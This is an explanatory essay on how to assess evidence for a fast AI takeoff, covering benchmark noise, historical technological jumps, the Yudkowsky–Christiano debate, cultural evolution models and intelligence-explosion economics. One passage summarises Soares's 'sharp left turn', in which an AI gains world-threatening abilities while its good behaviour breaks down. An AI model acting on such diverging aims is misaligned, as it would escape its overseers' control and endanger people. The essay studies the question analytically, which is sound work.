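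Opus 4.6 was such a point. At the low end of its range, it was no better than Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, and at the high end it was about twelve times better. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally either, but she still concluded that her January forecast, a median of 24 hours by the end of 2026, was much too low. It helps to repeat the test without the last point. If the break disappears, it is better to wait for another model before announcing one.

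Finally, Epoch AI found that for any one measure, other accelerating curves often predicted about as well as the two straight lines. All of these fits show that progress sped up, but they imply very different futures. The straight lines continue at a constant rate, while a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. The test can therefore establish a change in a particular measure over the period it covers, but not which of those futures to expect.

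It cannot identify the cause either. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power on each answer. These changes came within a few months of one another, so Epoch AI's split between two kinds of model would look much the same whichever had the largest effect. Separating their effects would take experiments that change one at a time.

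## Weigh past jumps as precedents

Claims of a jump need stronger evidence if jumps are rare, because a chart that seems to show one is then more likely to have a bad measure or a missing model behind it. People who argue about takeoff look for precedents in the history of technology, where large jumps seem to be rare, and in human evolution, where one kind of ape became vastly more powerful than its closest relatives in a short time by evolution's standards.

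### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) collects technological precedents for this debate. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused jumps, then gathered historical data on what those inventions might have improved. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship sizes, bridge spans, chess programs and deaths from syphilis. Because they chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

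Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. Many of these trends were too sparse or irregular to extrapolate with confidence. When the researchers counted only clear departures from the earlier trend, 12 trends still had a jump of more than a century, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

The George Washington Bridge is one of the ten. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the figures. The longest suspension span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

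Two of the other jumps were much larger. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which in 1858 could carry a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 2,085 years for a 140-character message. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, and AI Impacts puts the nuclear jump at roughly 7,000 years.

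Whether the cable and nuclear weapons count as jumps depends on the measure. The cable was so slow that any message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion than conventional weapons, although the evidence on cost is weak.

More generally, AI Impacts distinguishes a product's features, such as a ship's size, from measures of how well it does its main job. Counting doubtful cases, it found 32 jumps of a century or more among 16 features and none among six performance measures. The second count seems to omit two apparent jumps in early cotton ginning, which may only reflect poor records from the 1700s. The difference is large even with them included, so a jump in some feature of an AI model, such as its size, is weak evidence of a jump in how useful it is.

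Some jumps came from gradual progress that nobody could use at first. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner six years later, but it could not fly nearly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes then improved in speed and range. When two pilots crossed non-stop in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate on one of AI Impacts' measures.

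Grace thinks that someone watching the trends could have predicted the similar jump that came in 1957, when the Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile. Such a missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The record-setting aeroplane of 1945 flew at 288 knots. Steadily improving AI could likewise produce a jump once it became reliable enough to work unsupervised.

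### From a low rate to a forecast

AI Impacts knows of no compelling reason to expect a large jump in AI more than in any other technology, and it describes the general rate of such jumps as extremely low. But it reached this view when it had verified only about five cases. Jumps look more common in the finished survey, and Grace, one of its authors, found more of them than she had expected.

On average, each trend had a clear jump of more than a century's progress about once every thousand years. Taken at face value, this rate gives any one measure of AI about a 2% chance of such a jump over 20 years. But in the average trend, 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If an AI measure reaches ten new records a year, the chance would be 13% every year. This is surely too high, because a field that sets a record every few weeks probably moves in smaller steps than one that builds a great bridge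 every few decades. Still, the two estimates are too far apart for the survey to provide a precise probability for AI.

Past jumps may be more useful for judging what happens after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could conduct electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987, a new ceramic produced a jump equal to 140 years of progress at that rate, and the record then rose by about 5.7 degrees a year. Grace warns that this pattern comes from a quick look at the data. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, as Epoch AI found with reasoning models.

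Christiano expects jumps to be especially rare in the measures that matter most. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he argues that jumps become much rarer as a technology becomes more important and more people work on it. A new invention can improve in leaps because hardly anyone has tried to improve it, but at that stage it usually has little effect on the world. By the time an industry is spending billions, its engineers have found most of the easy gains. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky quotes a related argument that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could almost certainly have profited six months earlier by raising half as much to train one that merely transformed it.

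The survey partly supports Christiano, since performance measures jumped less than features did. But Grace lists the effect of effort as a question still to be investigated. The atomic bomb is also a difficult case for his view, because governments had always cared a great deal about explosives. Christiano calls it the outer limit of what seems plausible for AI. He adds that making the bomb significantly better value than conventional weapons would have taken a few more years and tens of billions of dollars more.

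### Smooth in hindsight

Yudkowsky finds these smooth curves less reassuring. Someone looking back can usually find a measure that rose smoothly, but people at the time may have been watching a different one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone would notice the rise from 5 to 15, which would lead only to a minor paper, but the same tripling from 66 to 200 would transform society.

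Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this using the board game Go. Christiano measured the strength of Go programs in "stones", a unit based on the gaps between amateur ranks. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and he estimated that AlphaZero was five or six years ahead of that trend. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the unit after the fact to make progress look predictable. He preferred Elo ratings, which score players by their results against one another.

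Christiano replied that his chart dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he also did the calculation in Elo points. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above a program from 2012, and earlier programs had improved by about 200 points a year. That was 16 years of progress in about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule. After some adjustments, he settled on about ten years. So Yudkowsky was wrong about when the chart was made, but the new calculation roughly doubled Christiano's estimate and brought it to AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump. But few people had worked on Go programs before DeepMind did, so Christiano's account would predict a jump there.

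The SS *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, is a better example for Yudkowsky. Compared with steady growth in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But Grace found that warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbolic curve, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The curve does not explain the jump very well, though, because it would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, about a decade after the ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

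But if Yudkowsky can dismiss any smooth curve as hindsight, no history of gradual progress can count against him. Christiano asked him to name technologies other than nuclear weapons that had affected the world as abruptly as Yudkowsky expected AI to. Yudkowsky suggested the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and Christiano answered that aeroplanes had to improve a lot before they mattered. Betting on an agreed measure would avoid this argument. Christiano was willing to make some bets but complained that Yudkowsky's view gave him few predictions that anyone could check in time.

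### From apes to people

Yudkowsky expects AI to be unlike earlier technologies, and he bases much of his case on human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor about seven million years ago. Human brains are now three to four times as large but built in much the same way. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, without being dramatically more powerful. A similar increase from chimpanzees to humans came with language, mathematics and spaceships. If a modest change to a brain can make that much difference, perhaps a modest change to an AI system can too.

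In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that evolution selected people for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and that the same mental abilities turned out to work for almost everything else, including building nuclear plants. He concludes that some small additions to a mind bring very wide gains, and that AI developers may come across such an addition before less general systems have had much effect on the economy.

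A later form of the argument is called the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects some team to eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training. It could master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world almost single-handedly. The AI would not need to redesign itself to do this, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

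Soares also expects the AI's good behaviour to break down at the same time. In his analogy, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception once they understood enough. This breakdown would make the turn so dangerous, but the prediction concerns what an AI would want, and it could be wrong even if AI abilities did jump. An AI with bad aims could also become dangerous gradually.

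### What was evolution selecting for?

Christiano answers that evolution had hardly been selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful. Being slightly better at science would do little to help a chimpanzee, so easy improvements could fail to appear for millions of years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that keeps designing better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales soar overnight when it does. AI companies already want their systems to be as useful as possible, so they should find such improvements early, while the systems are still weak.

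AI Impacts similarly argues that evolution selected for the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term. By that measure, it is unclear that humans were unusually far ahead of earlier human-like species.

Yudkowsky accepts that people are trying to build general AI and that this should change the curve. But he thinks Christiano has only shown that AI could develop differently from human intelligence, which is far from showing that it will develop smoothly. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks a more useful question, which is whether AI developers would fail to find simple changes like those that made apes much better at accumulating culture. The commenter argues that such changes must have existed, or humans would not have evolved.

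The history of reasoning models suggests that developers might miss a way to improve their models for a while. Companies had been investing heavily in language models for years before reasoning models raised both test scores and the rate of progress. Developers may have overlooked the opportunity, or earlier models may have been too weak to benefit from it. Either way, the gain was far smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, so reasoning models are much better evidence for moderate jumps than for enormous ones.

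### Knowledge that outlives its owner

In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope offered another explanation for the human leap. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die. They pass on their genes, but evolution changes those very slowly. Once people could pass on even a little of what they had learned, knowledge could build up much faster than genes could change.

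Pope estimates that if a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn outlives them, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. These numbers are little more than guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a huge factor to change the conclusion.

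On this account, humans took off because they began to use an enormous resource that evolution had been wasting. Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable resource left. Their models already learn from what people have written down, and although developers train each new model from scratch, they would gain little by building on earlier models instead. If each model takes ten times as much computing power as the one before, all the earlier models together took only about a ninth as much as the newest. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI contributes enough to AI research or learns to gather its own training data, but researchers can study both possibilities in current systems without relying on the comparison with evolution.

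Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope leaves out much of what drives human progress. People generate ideas and pass them on, but they also select the good ones and build on them. When scientists discover a mistake, they can drop it for good and leave it out of the next textbook. Byrnes thought the AI models available when he wrote could hardly do this, because they did not permanently retain what they worked out during a conversation. A system that could generate, select and accumulate ideas in any field might go far beyond human knowledge without help.

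Byrnes also wrote that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, which is now out of date. But he had already argued that success in mathematics might not carry over to fields such as law or military strategy, where a computer can't check the answer as it can check a formal proof. He guesses that the change will be more gradual than a single training run, possibly taking a couple of years, and that people will waste that time.

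Farming raises a further problem for Pope. People had been passing on knowledge for a very long time before some began to farm, a little over 10,000 years ago. Farmers had much the same brains as their ancestors, but their societies grew far larger and eventually developed writing, cities and science. This looks like a second leap, long after the supposed bottleneck had gone. Yudkowsky similarly points out that people could develop the knowledge needed for a nuclear plant very quickly by evolutionary standards, because it required no new kind of brain.

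Pope could reply that farming let people make fuller use of the same resource, since larger and denser populations contain more inventors and more people to learn from. That seems plausible, but then people did not get the whole benefit at once. AI might also have a second leap left, for instance if systems began to keep what they learned at work and share it with one another. Even so, the shift to farming took thousands of years, which is not sudden on a human timescale.

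### What prehistory changes

A single change in the brain does not explain the African record well, because early innovations there were scattered and sometimes disappeared again. If Klein had been right that a small change in the brain had enormous effects, the human revolution would have been an excellent precedent for Yudkowsky's view.

It also leaves a long delay to explain. People with modern-looking skeletons lived in Ethiopia at least 165,000 years ago, but for most of the time since then, humans had far less power than they do now. Whatever had changed in their brains was not enough by itself. This weakens the argument that a small improvement in AI would transform the world at once. But it also means that an ability can exist for a long time before it has dramatic effects, so the absence of such effects today would not show that AI is incapable of causing them.

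The Middle Stone Age covers only about the last 4% of the seven million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor, so its record cannot rule out an earlier jump. Paige and Perreault attribute the more complex stone tools made after about 600,000 years ago to cumulative culture, but a change in the brain might have made that culture possible. There are too few sites of that age to tell the two explanations apart.

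The African evidence fits a threshold in the accumulation of culture better than a sudden, late change in the brain. If groups forget skills about as often as they invent them, new habits will appear in one place and vanish in another. If larger or better-connected groups begin to gain skills faster than they lose them, knowledge can build up without anyone becoming cleverer. However, archaeologists have not shown that people crossed such a threshold at any particular time, and the same finds could have come from slow, uneven growth.

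Almost nothing about the timing carries over to AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the 500 million years of animal evolution with the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years since the common ancestor correspond to about one year, although the essay admits that the comparison is forced. The same method gives very different answers depending on the period chosen. Klein's burst, which took up to 10,000 years, corresponds to more than two years of AI history when measured against the past 300,000 years, about five weeks against seven million years, and about 12 hours against 500 million years.

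We can't infer from the human case how often such leaps happen either, because it is a single example and we wouldn't be here to discuss it if it hadn't happened. It is good evidence that a species can become enormously more powerful through a fairly small biological change combined with a long accumulation of knowledge. But AI developers use different methods and start with most of that knowledge already written down, so it is weak evidence that they will come across a similar change.

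The more useful lesson for AI is that a group's abilities may depend on more than how intelligent each member is. AI Impacts doubts that humans succeeded mainly because each person was much more intelligent than an ape, and suggests that language and other ways of thinking together may have mattered more. Most AI benchmarks test one model at a time, so they could miss an important change in how well systems learn from one another. A better test would let a group of AI systems work for a month without new information from people, then check whether they had learned anything they could keep and build on. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper would pass this test, as Byrnes points out.

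## Ask whether a gradual cause could tip into a sudden change

If skills build up only in groups that learn faster than they forget, one group could gain skills while another, smaller by a few dozen people, loses them. A gradual cause could therefore produce a sudden change.

Anthropologists have worked out how a gradual change in population size could tip a culture into sudden change, and economists have done something similar for AI that helps build better AI. The mathematics is fairly simple in both cases, and it shows where the tipping point would be and what it depends on.

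### How many people it takes to keep a skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) tries to explain how Tasmanians could have lost useful technology. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait in Australia had almost all of these and hundreds more. Earlier Tasmanians had also made bone tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every 3 stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappeared.

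In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most people end up worse than that person, because they misunderstand or forget part of the method, but a few do better through luck or experiment. In each generation, average skill changes by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *α* is the skill that people typically lose in copying, *β* is how much learners vary, and *N* is the number of learners. The constant 0.577 comes from the assumed distribution of results. Large groups have an advantage because their best learner is likely to be better, just as the tallest of a thousand people is usually taller than the tallest of ten.

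Skill holds steady when *N* equals *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577), which is about 227 people if *α*/*β* is 6. The table shows what happens to skill in smaller and larger populations, measured in units of *β*.

| Number of learners | Change per generation | Change after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.82 | −82 |
| 200 | −0.12 | −12 |
| 227 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | +0.10 | +10 |
| 1,000 | +1.48 | +148 |

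The rate of change in skill rises smoothly with population, going from negative to positive at 227, and the results take many generations to add up. Henrich expects a real group to stop losing skill once people have switched to simpler tools that they can copy well enough.

Harder skills need more people to sustain them: raising *α*/*β* from 6 to 8 raises the threshold from 227 learners to about 1,670. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000, people would keep getting better at the easier skill while losing the harder one. Henrich uses this to explain why Tasmanian stone tools gradually improved while bone tools vanished.

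### Why skills would come and go

Hunter-gatherer populations rise and fall with the climate, so a group near the threshold may cross it many times. Suppose a group with *α*/*β* of 6 has 300 learners for 50 generations, 150 for the next 50, and then 300 again. Suppose also that a tool requires 10 more units of skill than the group had at the start.

With 300 learners, the group gains 0.28 units per generation, so people can make the tool after about 36 generations. When the population halves, the group loses 0.41 units per generation, and the tool is gone by about generation 60. It returns only around generation 159, because the group first has to recover everything it lost. An archaeologist would see the tool appear, disappear and reappear across the layers, although people's brains had not changed.

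That resembles the African record much better than one permanent revolution does. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, tested whether population could explain that record. They simulated many small groups that exchanged members. Children learned from a parent first and could then improve by copying a more skilled adult. Beyond about 50 groups, adding more made little difference, and the results depended on how densely the groups lived and how far people moved between them.

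Powell and colleagues then took Europe's population density 45,000 years ago as their benchmark, since modern behaviour appears there at about that time. They used genetic data to estimate when other regions had reached the same density.

| Region | Estimated date of reaching Europe's density | Modern behaviour in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 101,000 years ago | Scattered signs from 90,000 to 70,000 years ago |
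| Middle East and North Africa | 40,000 years ago | Roughly the same time |
| Southern Asia | 52,000 years ago | About 30,000 years ago |
| Northern and central Asia | 40,000 years ago | About 22,000 years ago |

The dates fit fairly well in two regions and are about 20,000 years too early in the other two. Even the good matches are weaker than they look, because changing the European benchmark would move all the other dates. That benchmark is an effective population (the size of an idealised population with the same genetic variation) of 2,905, but the uncertainty range is 280 to almost 16,000.

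The genetic data also show no fall in Africa's population between 70,000 and 40,000 years ago, when many of the early innovations were missing. Powell and colleagues suggest their method could have missed repeated crashes, and the climate did get worse during part of that time. That may be right, but they had to assume the decline that would explain the disappearance.

### The case against population size

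*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the assumptions of these models and the evidence for them. It argues that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents and seldom seek out the best expert. If everyone copies only a parent, or whatever most people do, the link between population and skill disappears. People can also make up for the loss of a gifted teacher by practising more.

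They think the Tasmanian case fails as well. Bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians are known to have given up, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are surely harder to make. If so, the model is wrong about which skill would be lost.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that people usually learn from their parents first and then update their skills if they see someone doing better. Henrich's original paper had already covered the case where only some learners copy the best person and the rest match their parents on average. Change is then slower, but the threshold stays the same. Even if the rest learned nothing useful, the threshold would not rise by much. If half of the learners copied the best person,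 a group of 454 would include 227 who did, enough to keep the skill going.

However, the exact threshold is much more sensitive to assumptions than this reply suggests. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports the objection that the result may depend on the assumed distribution of skill, which makes exceptionally good learners fairly common. Under an ordinary bell curve with the same average loss and spread, the threshold for an *α*/*β* of 6 would be roughly 50,000 instead of 227. A tipping point would still exist, but few prehistoric groups would have reached it.

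Direct tests have had mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Only two found the expected link, and four found that technology varied only with the riskiness of the environment. Henrich and colleagues object that the unsupportive studies counted the people in each group, when the number who share information is what matters. In a simulation in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*, a group of 200 with occasional migrants could have a toolkit typical of a much larger isolated group.

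That is a fair objection, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody can count how many people shared information 80,000 years ago. Even a head count can be badly misleading. In *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022) describe a population that now has 1,000 people but had shrunk to 10 ten generations earlier. They would expect it to have about 41 variants of a cultural trait, while a stable population of 500 would have 223.

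The experiments are also inconclusive. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people making paper planes improved over the generations when they could learn from one earlier maker, but not when they could learn from two or four. Studying more planes may have overloaded their memory.

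The best evidence for a threshold comes from rock art. *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density* (Walker, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) models an innovation like an infectious disease. Communities pick it up from their neighbours and sometimes lose it, and it lasts only if it spreads faster than it dies out. In the model, the population density needed for an innovation to last is the square of the loss rate divided by the transmission rate, so doubling the loss rate quadruples the density needed.

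Walker and colleagues compared 119 dated rock art sites with estimates of ancient population based on climate and genetics. Their best estimate of the population threshold for rock art was about 12 people per 100 square kilometres. Only 5% of the rock art sites fell below it, compared with more than 40% of the other places and periods they examined. A model with a threshold fitted much better than one in which rock art increased in proportion to population. However, most of the sites are less than 10,000 years old, and outside Australia and western Europe the two models did about equally well. A tipping point in the much older African record therefore remains plausible but unproven.

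### When AI does the research

A similar calculation applies to AI research. Suppose AI does all the work of improving AI software, and the developer has a fixed number of chips. Better software lets the developer run more AI researchers, or better ones, on those chips. Assume that research effort rises in proportion to the software level, and that

software level = (cumulative research)^*r*

If *r* is 1.2, doubling the total amount of research ever done makes the software 2.3 times as good, so research goes 2.3 times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much new research, so it takes 2/2.3 = 0.87 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, the software becomes only 1.62 times as good, and the next doubling takes 1.23 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the last, so the tipping point is *r* = 1.

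The differences build up if the first doubling takes a year:

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 years | 6.5 years | 30 years |

With *r* at 1.2, any number of doublings would fit into less than eight years, so research would become infinite by a fixed date, which is impossible. Physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1, and the important question is how far software could improve before they do.

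The feedback is weak while people still do most of the research, just as AI barely changes total output while its share of the economy is small. AI's contribution could therefore grow steadily for years before the feedback made much difference.

Once AI systems matched human experts, the number of researchers could also rise abruptly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a leading company could run the equivalent of at least 2 million top researchers on the chips it already has, whereas such companies employ thousands. They divided the amount of text OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the amount a model produced on research tasks lasting up to a working day, and assumed that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's. If the estimate is roughly right, progress could speed up sharply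 even with *r* below 1, though the speed-up would fade.

### Estimates of the return to research

The estimates of *r* that researchers now rely on most come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Chan and colleagues report that its central estimates for three areas of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies entirely above 1. Earlier work by Erdil and colleagues, on fields such as computer vision and computer chess, put *r* at around 1.25, according to *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation that uses this estimate.

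Taken at face value, these figures put AI research above the threshold for acceleration. Using the average of the three central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all of this research, each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. (This ratio is lower than the 0.87 in the simpler example partly because the average implies an *r* of about 1.4.) Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast as today's in about a year and a half.

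To get there, software would have to become about 360 times as efficient on the same chips. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. Training time might also slow progress, since a large training run can take three months or more, which is too long for a company to produce a new generation every five weeks. The company could instead keep improving one model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that would go.

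The estimates of *r* come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips as well as researchers. Some software improvements work well only in large models, so the extra chips may account for part of the progress, and *r* would be lower if the number of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, and that count depends on where they drew the boundaries of each field.

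### Can more researchers replace more chips?

AI systems that do research need computing power to test ideas as well as to think of them. If a fixed number of chips allows only a fixed number of useful experiments, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. This is probably the strongest argument against a rapid acceleration in software alone.

How much this matters depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output and AI labour for one-third. Doubling the labour raises research effort by only 26%. This cuts the effective *r* to a third of its original value, so the original *r* would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate. All three of their central estimates of *r* are below 3.

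Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which is how easily one can replace the other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how far the companies shifted towards computing as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Extra labour can largely make up for a lack of computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but below that the shortage eventually holds research back however much labour there is.

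Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they measured computing power directly. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at near the size of the best models, they got about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In that case, progress could accelerate only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

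So the same 27 data points support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power each company used for research and assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. In the version based on large experiments, this assumption means that the number of experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

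Researchers would need fewer large experiments if small ones reliably predicted their results. Chan and colleagues note that developers already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research might improve those predictions. But small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models. They consider the evidence mixed and want more data, which seems right.

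Even if computing power is a real bottleneck, software progress could speed up a lot before reaching that limit. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, works through a common economic formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With the values he considers, unlimited AI labour could make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. If labour and computing power have equal weight in the formula, ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it about ten times as fast.

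Going from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI ones would be roughly a thousandfold increase. If a bottleneck limited the resulting speedup to ten years' progress in one year, the field would still end that year nine years ahead of the previous trend, just short of what AI Impacts calls a substantial jump. Such a bottleneck would rule out endless acceleration, but the difference might not matter much to a government trying to keep up.

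### From a fifth of jobs to all of them

Davidson had earlier used a model of this feedback, published in 2023, to forecast AI takeoff. In the model, AI's abilities depend on "effective compute", the physical computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of people's work, including designing chips and writing AI software, which makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

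Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do every job as to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the transition takes four years. If AI's help raises growth to a hundredfold a year after two years, it takes three. But if the gap is only a hundredfold, the transition takes two years even without AI's help. Such a forecast depends heavily on the size of the gap, for which there is very little evidence. It also covers only what AI could do, and employers might take much longer to use it.

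*GATE*, a later model, uses a return of 1.25 for software research but allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in one of the two numbers behind it, enough to put the return above or below 1. In July 2026, Davidson and three economists examined hardware and software research together. According to Chan and colleagues, the four found that automating both fast enough could in principle produce explosive growth, even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

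*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that simpler models combine: efficiency, which lets a company run more copies of an AI system on the same chips, and capability, which lets the system do work that only people could do before. If research needs many kinds of work that cannot replace one another, extra copies soon stop helping. For example, if the system cannot choose good experiments, people still have to choose them, no matter how many copies are running. Greater capability reduces the share of work that depends on people, so it may keep the feedback going when efficiency alone would not.

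This seems a more useful way to think about AI research than a single "software level". But the model leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, so we can't use it to tell whether those limits would stop the acceleration.

### What a smooth input can tell us

Smooth growth in spending, chips and AI's share of research is not enough to show that progress will be gradual, though people who expect gradual progress sometimes cite it. In these models, smooth growth in AI's contribution could make each doubling take more or less time than the last, depending on *r*. Similarly, Klein was right that a burst of new behaviour needed an explanation, but a slow rise in population might have been enough to cause it.

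Progress that accelerates because *r* is above 1 is not necessarily sudden. If the first doubling took a year, the tenth would take about 11 months with *r* at 1.01 and almost 13 months with *r* at 0.99. Nobody could tell these two cases apart for a long time. For takeoff to be sudden, *r* would have to be well above 1 and stay there long enough for progress to outpace people's ability to respond.

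A real population or research programme also changes as it grows. Powell and colleagues expect better technology to support more people, who would then help preserve and improve it. *Game-Changing Innovations* suggests that some inventions changed the conditions for later ones enough to cause abrupt cultural shifts without any outside trigger. In AI, a better way of learning from small experiments might similarly remove the bottleneck. The threshold can therefore move, so an estimate of which side of it we are on may not stay correct for long.

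### What would have to be measured

For prehistoric skills, we would need to know how many people learned from one another and how well they copied. Henrich hoped that archaeologists could estimate *α* and *β* by having people learn to make ancient tools. These experiments would show whether bone points were harder to pass on than bark canoes, but not how many learners there once were.

AI companies could directly measure most of what matters. To estimate *r*, researchers need to know how each company divides its spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how quickly its software has improved as a result. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report this kind of information in a standard form. Some of them work at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are well placed to know what information exists.

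Some of the answers require experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. If teams with a tenth of the computing power made nearly as much progress, computing power would look like a weak bottleneck, and if they made about a tenth as much, it would look like a severe one. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones, and measuring how much apparent software progress comes from better data.

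The most direct test is whether software improves faster and faster while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay the same. A company that speeds up while buying more chips has not passed this test, even if AI did much of the work. Chan and colleagues, citing a July 2026 analysis, conclude that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

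It would also take time to notice that the test had been passed. With *r* at 1.2, the second doubling takes only 13% less time than the first, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. The sixth takes half as long as the first, which would be much harder to miss, but by then software research would already be progressing at twice its initial percentage rate. Companies that start keeping comparable records only when they suspect an acceleration will have no data on earlier doublings to check it against.

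## Work through a full example: Anthropic's progress in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above every earlier model the company had measured. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Commentators took both as possible signs of a takeoff, but a jump in one model's scores and a faster rate of improvement need different tests.

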